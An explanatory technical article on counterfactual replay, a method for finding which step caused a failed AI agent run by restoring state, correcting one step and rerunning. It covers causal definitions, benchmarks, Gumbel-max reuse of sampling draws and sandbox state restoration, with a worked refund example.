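# Counterfactual replay: re-running a failed AI agent run with one step corrected to find what caused the failure

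## What counterfactual replay is

Counterfactual replay is a method for finding out why an AI agent failed at a task. An engineer uses the record of the failed run to restore the agent and its environment to the moment before a suspect step, corrects that one step, and lets the agent continue. If the agent now succeeds, and would not have succeeded on a second try without the correction, this is evidence that the step caused the failure. The usual alternative is to read the record and judge which step went wrong, without testing that judgment.

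### Runs, steps and outcome checks

An AI agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a database search or a payment function. The model names a tool and gives the input for it, the program makes the call and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. The agent's environment is everything the tools can read or change.

Several agents can share a task by sending each other messages. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied one such team, Magentic-One, in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Its orchestrator plans and gives orders to four other agents, which write code, execute it, read files and browse the web. The team gave a wrong answer to a question about one baseball player's 1977 season after exchanging 71 messages, and to a question about the birthplaces of US presidents after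 90.

A run, or trajectory, is the ordered record of such an attempt: what the agents wrote and did, what their tools returned, and how the task ended. A step is one entry in that record, either an agent's message or a tool call with its result. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next step based on what it has seen. Here the policy is a language model that samples its output, so the same agent may act differently in the same situation. The outcome check determines whether the finished run succeeded or failed, for instance by comparing the answer with a known one or by inspecting the database the agents changed.

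### A constructed example

The following twelve-step run is made up. An online shop delivered a €240 order eight days late, and the customer wants compensation. The shop's written refund rules used to grant 10% of the price for such a delay and now grant 25%.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | Opens the customer's ticket |
| 2 | Planning | Asks the research agent for the order details and the refund policy |
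| 3 | Research | Looks up the order: €240, eight days late |
| 4 | Research | Searches the shop's documents, which returns the old refund policy and the current one |
| 5 | Research | Reports that late orders earn 10% |
| 6 | Planning | Computes 10% of €240, which is €24 |
| 7 | Planning | Tells the executing agent to refund €24 |
| 8 | Executing | Looks up the customer's payment details |
| 9 | Executing | Checks for earlier refunds and finds none |
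| 10 | Executing | Pays €24 |
| 11 | Executing | Emails the customer a confirmation |
| 12 | Planning | Closes the ticket |

The outcome check compares the shop's ledger with the sum due under the current refund policy, €60, and the run fails.

The harm happened at step 10, when the shop paid the wrong sum. But the executing agent followed its payment instructions exactly, and the planning agent's arithmetic at step 6 was right for the figure it had. The error entered at step 5, when the research agent had both documents and forwarded the old one.

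Recorded runs go wrong in the same way. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a browsing agent fetched a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, an assistant agent compared two rankings and overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, so the answer at step 19 was five shared films instead of six. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the introduction of an error its origin, carrying it forward propagation, and exposing it manifestation. In the refund run, step 5 is the origin, steps 6 and 7 are the propagation, and step 10 is the manifestation.

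Later steps can also look worse than the one that caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. A plausible but wrong tool input can cause a series of error messages and failed retries, and anyone who scores each step on its own will tend to blame a retry. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's later attempts to recover go wrong again.

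### The decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the usual definition of a failure's cause. An agent's mistake is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action turns the failed run into a success. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later steps follow from the correction. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause.

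In symbols, let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after a correction of agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$. Then

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1-Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

This product is 1 when the mistake is decisive and 0 when it is not. The cause is the earliest decisive error:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

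The pair $(i^*,t^*)$ names the responsible agent and the decisive step.

The refund run shows why the definition needs both "mistake" and "earliest". The run would have succeeded if the executing agent had paid €60 at step 10 or if the planning agent had written €60 at step 7, but the earliest-step rule selects step 5. A request at step 2 for "the current refund policy, not the old one" might also have saved the run, but step 2 contains no mistake to correct.

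This definition has two practical problems. Zhang and colleagues assume that the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", but real agents continue under their own policy and may make another mistake. The formula also gives each corrected run a single outcome, although agents that sample their output sometimes recover by luck.

Not every failure has a single decisive step, and some need two corrections at once. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) used a narrower definition, the first action after which the goal is out of reach. Replay confirmed such a step in only 66 of 596 failed customer-service runs. In most of the remaining failures, the agent gave up while the goal was still attainable. Giving up could itself be the decisive error under the definition of Zhang and colleagues, so the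 low count does not directly apply to their definition. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, the earliest step at which the state deviated in a way that led to the failure. They are the same step in the refund run, but the origin can also come earlier.

### Who&When: a counterfactual definition with labels from reading

Zhang and colleagues published their definition together with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the agent teams behind 126 of the runs, which average 8.7 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One and average 51.6 steps.

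The definition is about what would have happened after a correction, but the labels come from people reading logs, as *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, marked between 15% and 30% of their own as uncertain, and discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts their initial disagreement at about 20%, while *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts it at more than 50%. Ma and colleagues also rechecked 29 of the runs and found the label doubtful in 14. In seven of those, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. Part of the difficulty is that the logs contain only the agents' outputs, not their inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases.

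Language models at first did badly at finding the labelled step. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the log all at once, read it one step at a time, or narrow it down by halves. Reading one step at a time worked best, with an average accuracy of 14.2%. On the long Magentic-One runs, no method scored above 8.8%, compared with 4.2% for random guessing.

Deng and colleagues surpassed those figures in October 2026, reaching 52.7% over all 184 runs. Comparing this with the earlier 14.2% somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 14.2% weights the short and long groups of runs equally, while the pooled 52.7% gives more weight to the short runs. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, report 55.2% on the short runs and 29.3% on the long ones. Newer models do not explain the whole rise. In *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang,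 2026), three recent models found between 10% and 28% of the labelled steps when given the log all at once, and 45% to 47% when the input was better organised.

All these scores measure agreement with the three experts. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to correct the steps their method identifies, rerun the tasks and see whether they succeed.

### The procedure

Replay carries out that test. The steps before the one under test form the prefix, which replay holds fixed. The single change is the correction (in causal inference, an intervention), and a fresh execution of the rest of the run from the restored state is a continuation. The procedure is then:

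1. Choose the step to test and write the correction that will take its place.
2. Restore the agents and their environment to the state just before that step.
3. Insert the correction and change nothing else.
4. Let the agents continue under their own policy until the task ends.
5. Apply the outcome check, and compare the result with continuations in which the original step stays in place.

In the refund run, steps 1 to 4 are the prefix. The correction replaces the report at step 5 with one that gives 25%. The replay discards the old steps 6 to 12, the planning agent redoes its calculation, and the outcome check tests whether the ledger shows €60.

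*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) gives two reasons not to restart the whole task with better instructions: a full rerun is costly, and its later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change. A research agent that started over might word its search differently at step 4 and never see the old refund policy. The customer would get the right amount, but we would learn nothing about step 5.

### Where the method came from

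Programmers used replay for debugging long before they had AI agents. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that records a run of a program such as Firefox and plays it back exactly, so that a developer can work backwards from a failure. During playback, rr supplies the recorded results of file operations instead of repeating them. This works as long as the playback matches the recording, but a corrected agent run deliberately departs from it. After the correction, the agents may make tool calls that have no recorded results, so they need an environment that can return results for them.

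Interactive tools then let developers rewind agent conversations. Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers, who complained that they could not interrupt long conversations and could read them only afterward. The researchers built AGDebugger, which saves the agents' state before every message, including state that the agents' tools may have altered, so that a developer can go back, edit a message and let the team continue. The 14 people who tried it mostly used edits to make instructions more specific, simplify the agents' tasks or change the plan. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves similar checkpoints that a developer can branch from. With both tools, a person has to choose and make every edit.

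In September 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented *AgenTracer*, the first automated system for labelling failed multi-agent runs by counterfactual replay. They used the labels to train a small model that diagnoses failures from the log. In December 2025, Ma and colleagues presented DoVer, in which a language model picks a step that may have caused the failure, rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point, and has the system continue from there. On Magentic-One, this turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes. It also confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the model's hypotheses about the cause, and left the rest unresolved.

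Researchers began using replay in benchmarks in 2026. Chen and colleagues released 220 failed runs with environments for re-running them. Letting a diagnosing agent rerun parts of a task raised its step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, though this was again measured against expert labels. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) instead scored 13 models by whether the single action each proposed made the original agent succeed more often than it did without help. The tests used a simulated shop with refunds to pay and an outdated policy stored alongside the current one.

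### When replay is possible

Replay works only if someone can restore the state, check the outcome and safely repeat the actions. For the refund run, restoring the state means recovering the three agents' message histories as they stood after step 4 and a shop database with no €24 payment. Before any attempt to assign blame, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines whether a reconstructed state is good enough to support any conclusion.

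The outcome is easy to check in this example because the right sum is known to the cent. A task such as "write a useful market report" has no such test, and an inconsistent judge could change the outcome even if the correction had no effect.

Safety is the condition most likely to rule out replay. Steps 10 and 11 pay the customer and send an email. Running ten continuations on the live shop could pay the customer ten times, so the engineer needs a copy of the shop that makes no real payments and sends no real emails. Companies do not always have one. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents in production, prescribes controlled replay only "where feasible" and uses the label "unknown" when nobody can isolate the cause.

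If an engineer can't replay a run, they can use the method of Jiang and colleagues, in which a language model proposes repairs to the recorded run and estimates whether they would have worked. The method identifies the labelled step in 44.4% of the short Who&When runs, but it doesn't execute the repairs to check those estimates.

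## Deciding which causal question the replay should answer

Suppose an engineer replays the refund run many times with the report at step 5 corrected to 25%, and 60% of the continuations refund the right €60. The 60% measures how often the system succeeds from this point when the report is right, which is useful to someone who wants to improve the system. Someone who has to explain the wrong refund needs a different figure, the probability that this particular run would have succeeded if the report had been right. With the numbers used below, that probability could be anywhere from 43% to 86%, and more replays would not narrow the range.

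### An agent run as a structural causal model

A causal model predicts the effects of interventions on a system and gives the truth or probability of counterfactual claims about it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*). In a structural causal model, as Oberst and Sontag (2019) define it in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, a function computes each variable from the variables that directly influence it and one hidden random variable. The hidden variables are independent of each other and are the only source of chance in the system, so their values determine all the other variables.

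Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, models an agent run this way. With the random draws written out, each step is

$$a_k=f(h_k,U_k),\qquad o_k=g(e_k,a_k,V_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is everything the agent has seen before step $k$, and $a_k$ is the message or tool call it produces. If it calls a tool, $e_k$ is the state of the environment at the time of the call and $o_k$ is the result. The hidden variable $U_k$ covers the random draws the language model uses to pick its words and any variation in the provider's hardware. $V_k$ covers chance events in the environment, such as a payment service timing out. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the finished run passes the outcome check and 0 if it fails.

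The log of a run normally records the agents' words but not the random draws that selected them, so nobody can look up what the agents would have done with a different message.

An intervention replaces one of the functions with a fixed value. Correcting step 5 sets the research agent's message to "late orders earn 25%", whatever $f$ would have produced. In Pearl's notation this is $do(a_5=a_5^*)$, where $a_5^*$ is the corrected message. The other functions stay the same, so the planning agent reads the new message and responds under its own policy.

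### The interventional and the counterfactual question

The interventional question is how often the system would succeed with this step corrected. The answer is a success rate over all the random draws that might come next. The counterfactual question is whether this particular run would have succeeded with the step corrected. That depends on the random draws in this run, and the failure is evidence about what they were.

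Oberst and Sontag illustrate the backward-looking question with medical malpractice. Establishing fault requires showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care, not just that a treatment usually helps. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents between distributional questions, which compare rates over repeated continuations, and pathwise questions, which compare two versions of one run under the same randomness.

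Zhang and colleagues' definition of the decisive error sounds counterfactual, since it depends on whether a correction turns this failed run into a success. Most replay methods test this by letting the agents continue with fresh random draws, which answers the interventional question instead.

### Abduction, action and prediction

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a three-step procedure for computing a counterfactual from a structural causal model. The first step, abduction, is to infer the values of the hidden variables from what happened. The second, action, is to make the change in the model. The third, prediction, is to compute what follows from the change, using those inferred values.

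In the refund run, abduction starts from the record. The planning agent accepted the 10% without opening the policy, and it multiplied correctly. The payment went through at step 10. An engineer can therefore rule out any draws that would have made the planning agent check the policy or multiply incorrectly, or made the payment service fail. The action step replaces the 10% in the research agent's report with 25%. For the prediction, the engineer works forward from step 6 using only draws that fit the record. If the planning agent would also have accepted 25% without checking the policy, it computes €60 and the run succeeds.

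Ordinary replay performs the action and the prediction but leaves out the abduction. It needs none for steps 1 to 4, because the prefix already fixes what happened there. From step 6 onward, though, the agents get new draws. The planning agent may now make an arithmetic mistake that it did not make in the recorded run, and the payment service may time out although it worked that day. The continuations share the failed run's beginning but not its luck. So the replay measures

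$$P\bigl(Y=1\mid h_5,\;do(a_5=a_5^*)\bigr)$$

which is an interventional probability for this prefix, despite the name "counterfactual replay".

### Why the answer lies between 0.43 and 0.86

Suppose continuations with the original report succeed with probability 0.3, because the planning agent sometimes opens the policy and notices the mistake. Continuations with the corrected report succeed with probability 0.6. The rest fail for other reasons, such as the planning agent leaving the delivery charge out of the price. Assume also that the engineer has run so many continuations that both figures are exact.

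Suppose there are 100 equally likely sets of random draws for everything after step 5. Each set produces one outcome with the original report and one with the corrected report. Thirty sets succeed with the original and 60 with the corrected one, but these totals don't determine how many sets succeed with both. The table gives three possibilities.

| How the outcomes go together | Both succeed | Only the original succeeds | Only the corrected succeeds | Neither succeeds | Corrected succeeds, given that the original failed |
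|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correction never hurts | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30/70 = 0.43 |
| The outcomes are unrelated | 18 | 12 | 42 | 28 | 42/70 = 0.60 |
| The successes never overlap | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60/70 = 0.86 |

The actual run failed, so its draws belong to one of the 70 sets that fail with the original report. The counterfactual probability is the share of those 70 that would have succeeded with the corrected one. If $q$ is the probability that a set of draws succeeds with both reports, then

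$$P(Y_{\text{corrected}}=1\mid Y_{\text{original}}=0)=\frac{0.6-q}{0.7}$$

The overlap $q$ is at most 0.3, because only 0.3 of the draws succeed with the original report. It can be as low as 0, because 0.3 and 0.6 add up to less than 1. Setting $q=0.3$ gives $0.3/0.7=0.43$, and $q=0$ gives $0.6/0.7=0.86$.

Running more continuations gives no information about $q$, because each one contains either the original report or the corrected one and doesn't show what the same draws would have produced with the other.

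Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of sufficiency. They derive its bounds for any pair of success rates. With $p_0$ for the original step and $p_1$ for the corrected one,

$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{1-p_0}\;\le\;\text{PS}\;\le\;\frac{\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)}{1-p_0}$$

They also show that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can tighten them without another assumption. The formula requires that no hidden factor influences both which report the planning agent gets and how the run ends. This holds in the model above because the draws after step 5 are independent of the draw that produced the report.

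The usual extra assumption is monotonicity: the correction never turns a success into a failure. Oberst and Sontag give a simple mechanism with this property. A number between 0 and 1 is drawn at random, and the run succeeds if the number is at most 0.3 with the original report, or at most 0.6 with the corrected one. The actual run failed, so its number was above 0.3. The corrected run reuses that number and succeeds if it is no higher than 0.6, which has probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

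But the same replay data also fit a different mechanism, in which the corrected run succeeds whenever the number is above 0.4. The corrected run's success rate is still 0.6, but all its successes now fall in the range where the original fails, so the answer becomes 0.86.

Monotonicity is often plausible for agents, but not always. A planning agent that finds 10% suspiciously low might open the policy and learn that the delivery charge counts toward the refund. If the agent is given the correct 25%, it has no reason to open the policy and gets the refund amount wrong, so the correction makes the outcome worse.

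Information about the particular run can narrow the range. Suppose the payment service is up in 60% of continuations, whichever report the planning agent gets. When it is up, the corrected report always leads to success and the original does so half the time. When it is down, every run fails. The success rates are again 0.6 and 0.3. If the log shows that the service was up during the failed run, the corrected report would certainly have saved it. If the service was down, no change at step 5 would have. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a medical use of the same idea. In a breast-cancer study of 192 patients, Kuroki and Cai computed bounds within groups of similar patients and averaged them. The upper bound on the probability that treatment made the difference fell from 0.237 to 0.168.

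### Choosing between the two

The interventional question is normally the right one for repairing an agent system. The developer wants to know whether a better report at step 5 raises the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 for future customers, whose runs will have their own random draws. The draws of a past run matter when there is a dispute about that run, for instance over whether the supplier of the research agent owes the shop compensation.

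The causal question also needs to specify the intervention. Shah's basic test reruns a step instead of correcting it. If the research agent would report 10% in four out of five attempts and the correct 25% in the other, rerunning step 5 gives a success rate of $0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.6=0.36$. That is barely above the 0.3 rate with the wrong report, although a correct report doubles the rate. The difference is small because the agent seldom fixes the mistake by trying again, not because the mistake is unimportant.

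### Reusing a model's random draws

Answering the counterfactual question requires reusing the failed run's random draws in the corrected run. This is possible in principle with language models because their randomness enters at a known step. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler then uses a random draw to pick one.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampler based on the Gumbel-max trick. For every token $v$ it draws a random number $U_v$ from a fixed bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum:

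$$t=\arg\max_{v}\,\{\log P(v)+U_v\}$$

This selects each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would, but it keeps the random numbers separate from the probabilities. A developer can therefore store the random numbers and reuse them with other probabilities.

If token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.4, the sums of log probability and random number are −0.31 for A and −0.52 for B, so the sampler picks A. If a correction earlier in the text raises A's probability to 0.7, the same random numbers give −0.16 and −0.80, and the sampler still picks A. If the correction lowers A's probability to 0.5, the sums are −0.49 and −0.29, and the sampler switches to B.

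Storing all the random numbers would take a lot of memory, so Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each token and regenerate the numbers when needed. Restarting the model with the same seed would not work because the new input has a different length, so the draws would no longer line up with the tokens.

In one of their examples, a model answers, "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples the rest afresh, the model may continue by thanking the user for asking. With the original random numbers, it continues, "It is the color of lavender." In a longer example, they renamed a story's heroine from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. The version that reused the random numbers followed the original closely at first, but it ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love, whereas Lyra had lost everything.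 They also tested 4,000 single-token changes to answers from two small models, and reusing the random numbers kept the rest of the text closer to the original than fresh sampling did.

If nobody stored the random draws, you can still infer likely values from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives an algorithm for sampling random numbers that would have produced the observed words, but it needs the model's token probabilities.

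Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, extended the method to an agent with an environment. Their agent configures a simulated mobile network from a written request, and the counterfactual question is how the network would have performed after a different request. They reuse the language model's stored draws. The mobile network's hidden conditions aren't recorded, so a neural network infers them from the measured performance. Over 100 test cases, the predicted data throughput had a mean error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the real system, which was itself emulated in these tests. The true answer in each case came from rerunning that emulator with the same random seed, which isn't possible with a live network. The agent acted only once per episode, so the experiment didn't test whether reused draws stay useful over a long run.

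There is reason to doubt that they would, because once two texts diverge, the stored draw for the fortieth token of the old message gets applied to the fortieth token of the new one, and the two tokens may be unrelated. Shah leaves sharing random numbers between branches to future work because it is hard when the contexts differ. Many developers couldn't try this anyway, because they use hosted models whose provider doesn't expose the sampler. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that pathwise replay may be unavailable on hosted models, and it was unavailable in the one case they tried.

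### The assumption nobody can test

Gumbel-max sampling has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability, which means the original choice changes only if some alternative has become more likely relative to it. With two possible outcomes, this implies monotonicity, so if a single Gumbel-max draw decided between success and failure, the answer in the refund example would be 0.43. But a real run contains thousands of draws, and stability for each token does not guarantee that a correction never hurts the final outcome, so the answer for the whole run could still lie anywhere in the range.

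The property is also a choice that data cannot confirm. Oberst and Sontag show this with a sampler that lays the options side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each as wide as its probability, and picks the one under a random point. Suppose that A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the point falls at 0.3, which selects B. After an intervention, the probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. With the options in alphabetical order, the same point now selects C. If C and D had been in the opposite order from the start, it would select D. Both samplers produce identical statistics before and after the intervention, so no amount of sampled text could distinguish them. Gumbel-max rules out the switch to C because C became less likely while B did not. That seems sensible, but Chatzi and colleagues themselves cite work by Haugh and Singal arguing that each application has to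 justify the assumption.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to the whole approach. In his view, a language model is meant to be random, and a particular sampler is only one way of implementing it. The recorded output shows only what the model did with the actual input, not what it would have done with another, so the right way to generate a counterfactual is to run the model on the changed input. In the refund run, with nothing hidden in the environment, this makes the counterfactual probability 0.6, the same as the interventional one, and ordinary replay is enough to estimate it. On this account, Gumbel-max adds a preference for outputs close to the original. That may be useful in some applications, but it gets in the way of finding a small change with a large effect, which is usually the goal when searching for the cause of a failure.

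I find the argument for resampling persuasive for the model's word choices, but less so for the environment. Whether the payment service was up when the run failed is a known fact, and a replay that picks the service's status at random discards it.

### Counterfactuals about meaning instead of tokens

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, accept that the recorded action carries information but think that reusing token-level draws extracts the wrong kind. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Token-level methods raise the probability of "2" because the agent chose that token before, so they make a cautious agent act recklessly in the counterfactual.

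Their alternative is to describe the action by its meaning, here "cautious" or "courageous", and perform the abduction on that description. The agent hid from the bear, so caution becomes more likely in the lion scene, and the method raises the probability of the options that count as cautious there. An expert or a second language model can supply the categories. Because the method only needs samples of the agent's actions, it also works with a hosted model whose sampler can't be accessed.

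In the refund run, a useful description of step 6 might be "takes the reported figure on trust". An agent that trusted 10% would probably also trust 25%, which raises the estimated chance that the correction would have saved the run. If the engineer had described the step as "computes a refund of less than €30", the same method would favor continuations that pay too little. Pona and colleagues advise against categories that are too broad or too narrow, but choosing them still takes judgment. On a choice-based game and two text-generation tasks, their counterfactuals matched the meaning of the original actions better than token-level ones did. The method is designed to produce that match, so the result doesn't show that the counterfactuals are true.

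### Methods that imagine the rerun

Some diagnostic tools use the names of Pearl's three steps for other procedures. In *Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026), "abduction" means checking the claims in a failed run against scientific literature and listing the false ones. A planning agent then corrects some of them, and the original agent continues from the restored state with fresh sampling. This is ordinary replay, and it repaired 65 of 141 failed runs on questions about proteins. Some of the 65 may be lucky recoveries, because the planning agent may keep trying different corrections until one works, and a single success counts as proof of the cause.

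Other methods never rerun anything. West, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, give a language model the complete log of a failed run, with a number in front of every step, and a prompt with three parts:

1. Abduction: name the hidden reason for a suspicious action, such as a gap in the agent's knowledge or a wrong assumption.
2. Action: write down the smallest specific correction, the action that the agent should have taken.
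3. Prediction: imagine the next three to five turns after that correction and judge whether the task would now succeed.

The model does this for each error it considers, all in one response, and names the earliest step whose correction it predicts would make the task succeed. The abduction here produces a plausible explanation in words but does not recover the random draws or the state of the environment.

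Using the open model gpt-oss-120b, West and colleagues found the labelled step in 47.5% of the short Who&When runs and 29.3% of the long ones. A plain request to find the mistake in the log found it in 16.7% and 12.1%. Leaving out abduction lowered the method's scores to 41.1% and 20.7%, and leaving out prediction lowered them to 40.3% and 17.2%.

Numbering the steps had the largest effect, though it has nothing to do with causation. Without the numbers, accuracy on the short runs dropped to 17.8%, about one point above the plain request, even with the three-part prompt. West and colleagues report no test of the plain request with numbered steps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from causal reasoning and how much from the numbering. Luo and colleagues saw a comparable jump just from organising the input better.

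In *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model considers imagined corrections only after narrowing down the steps that might have caused the failure. It first writes down how the task should go, without seeing the intermediate steps. It then summarizes the log at several levels of detail and marks the steps that depart from that expectation. Next, it labels how these steps depend on each other, to separate an error from later steps that only pass it on. For each of up to three remaining candidates, it judges whether correcting the step would lead to the right answer if the earlier steps stayed fixed and the later ones adapted. Finally, it compares the chosen step with those up to two steps away.

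The best configurations found the labelled step in 46.0% of the short runs and 29.1% of the long ones, almost the same as West and colleagues' results. On the long runs, about half of the answers fell within five steps of the label. Rafi and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Removing the layered summary reduced accuracy the most, from 42.0% to 31.7% on the short runs with the model used for these tests. They did not remove the imagined correction, so its contribution is unknown. They acknowledge that the method relies on the model's judgment at several stages and that an early misjudgment can carry through to the result.

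Pakhomov and Nijkamp list AgentLocate, RAFFLES and DuoTrace as other methods that reason about a correction without executing it. *DCFA* (2026) likewise has a language model perform what it calls "counterfactual-inspired validation".

### What an imagined rerun lacks, and why people use it

In the refund example, the corrected run still fails 40% of the time, often because the planning agent leaves out the delivery charge. The failed log doesn't show this tendency. A language model that reads the log and imagines step 5 corrected will most likely assume that the planning agent computes €60 and conclude that the run succeeds. Finding the second problem requires running actual continuations, because they contain the planning agent's own choices, real tool results and a real outcome check, while an imagined rerun contains only the judging model's expectations about them.

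The short horizon adds to the problem. The wrong payment comes five steps after the wrong report, just within the three to five turns that West and colleagues have the model simulate. In a long Who&When run, those turns cover only a small part of the run between an early error and the end, so the model has to guess the outcome.

The accuracy scores don't fill this gap either, because they only measure agreement with people who also judged the runs from their logs.

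Still, imagining a rerun takes little computation. The prompt of West and colleagues takes about 25% more time and text than asking for the mistake directly. Actually continuing the refund run from step 6 ten times would take about 70 steps, and ten more continuations with the original report would double that. Some runs cannot be repeated at all, for instance because a website has changed or only the log remains. In those cases, an imagined rerun can still suggest where to look. When replay is possible, an imagined rerun can supply the candidates to test, as a language model does in DoVer.

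Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a causal claim from a method that does not rerun the failed run in question, if someone has validated the method by executing interventions on representative failures and has reported its error rate. Neither West and colleagues nor Rafi and colleagues have done this. A team with a safe copy of its system could do it by replaying a sample of its failures and counting how often the verdict from the imagined replay matches the result of the real one.

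## Restoring the run to the moment before the suspect step

For an agent that only writes text, restoring the state before the suspect step only requires cutting off the message history just before that step. Dong, Du and colleagues point out in *DeltaBox* (2026) that this does not work for an agent that acts on a computer. Its commands delete files and install packages, and editing the history does not undo those changes.

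### What belongs to the state

The table lists the parts of the refund run's state, restored to the moment before step 5. Some details, such as the 30-day limit, are additions to the example.

| Part of the state | In the refund run | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and databases | The ledger contains no €24 payment | At step 9, the executing agent finds the €24 and pays only the difference, or nothing |
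| Message histories and memory | The research agent has seen both policies, the planning agent neither | The planning agent already knows a figure that it should get from the report |
| Pending messages and their order | The planning agent's request is still waiting for an answer | An agent never replies, or replies to a different message first |
| Running programs and open connections | The executing agent is logged in to the payment service | The payment fails because the login is gone |
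| Clock | The customer is within a 30-day limit for claims | A replay six weeks later treats the claim as too late |
| Random-number streams | A simulated payment service uses one to decide which calls time out | A call that worked in the recorded run now times out |

These parts also have to match. If an engineer restores only the files, a running program still has contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. If the engineer restores only the program, its memory refers to files that have since changed. Dong and colleagues note that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset files with the version-control program Git, which does not restore the state of running programs.

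Some systems avoid this problem by leaving nothing in memory between actions. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that discards and rebuilds an agent's sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent acts. The system does this only if every action runs as a fresh program, has finished, and saves its lasting changes in designated folders. If a background server or open connection remains, the system keeps the sandbox running.

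Restoring a run may also leave out some of the saved state on purpose. In the system that *Agent libOS* (2026) describes, a checkpoint includes messages and the model's pending actions, but a new branch from that checkpoint discards the pending actions and any permissions that have since expired. This is sensible for security, but the branch may then fail at a step that the original agent had permission to take.

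### Re-executing the recorded actions

The most direct method is to return to the initial state and rerun the recorded tool calls in order, without calling the model. After each call, the engineer compares the result with the log. Canale and Soulis do this in their simulated shop and require every result to match byte for byte before they apply a correction. This is easy in their shop because its entire state is one data structure and its tools involve no randomness. Refunds and emails are only entries in that structure, so resetting the shop removes them.

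Runs that involve real software are harder to repeat. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured coding agents' chance of success from different points in a run, which required restoring the state at those points. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects. For each run, the researchers started a fresh container, a type of sandbox, and re-executed the recorded commands with their original time limits. After each command, they compared the printed output, return code and changed files with the record.

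Some differences are harmless, such as the time of day in a test report. Shen and colleagues therefore wrote 26 normalisation rules that mask timestamps, durations, temporary file paths, memory addresses and similar values. They finalised the rules before the first agent run, so they could not keep adding exceptions until every run matched.

Under these rules, 70 of 94 runs (74%) replayed, as did 72% of the runs by a second, weaker agent. In 22 of the first agent's 24 runs that did not replay, the first mismatch was in the printed output, where commands had produced random tokens, automatically generated names, or lists whose order changes between executions. No rule could recognise these from their context. Half of the mismatches had appeared by step 17.

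Shen and colleagues dropped these runs and drew replacements from runs of similar length that had ended the same way. They could have replaced the new output with the recorded one and continued, but the container would still have been in a different state from the one the agent had originally faced. The result would then have measured how likely a different run was to succeed.

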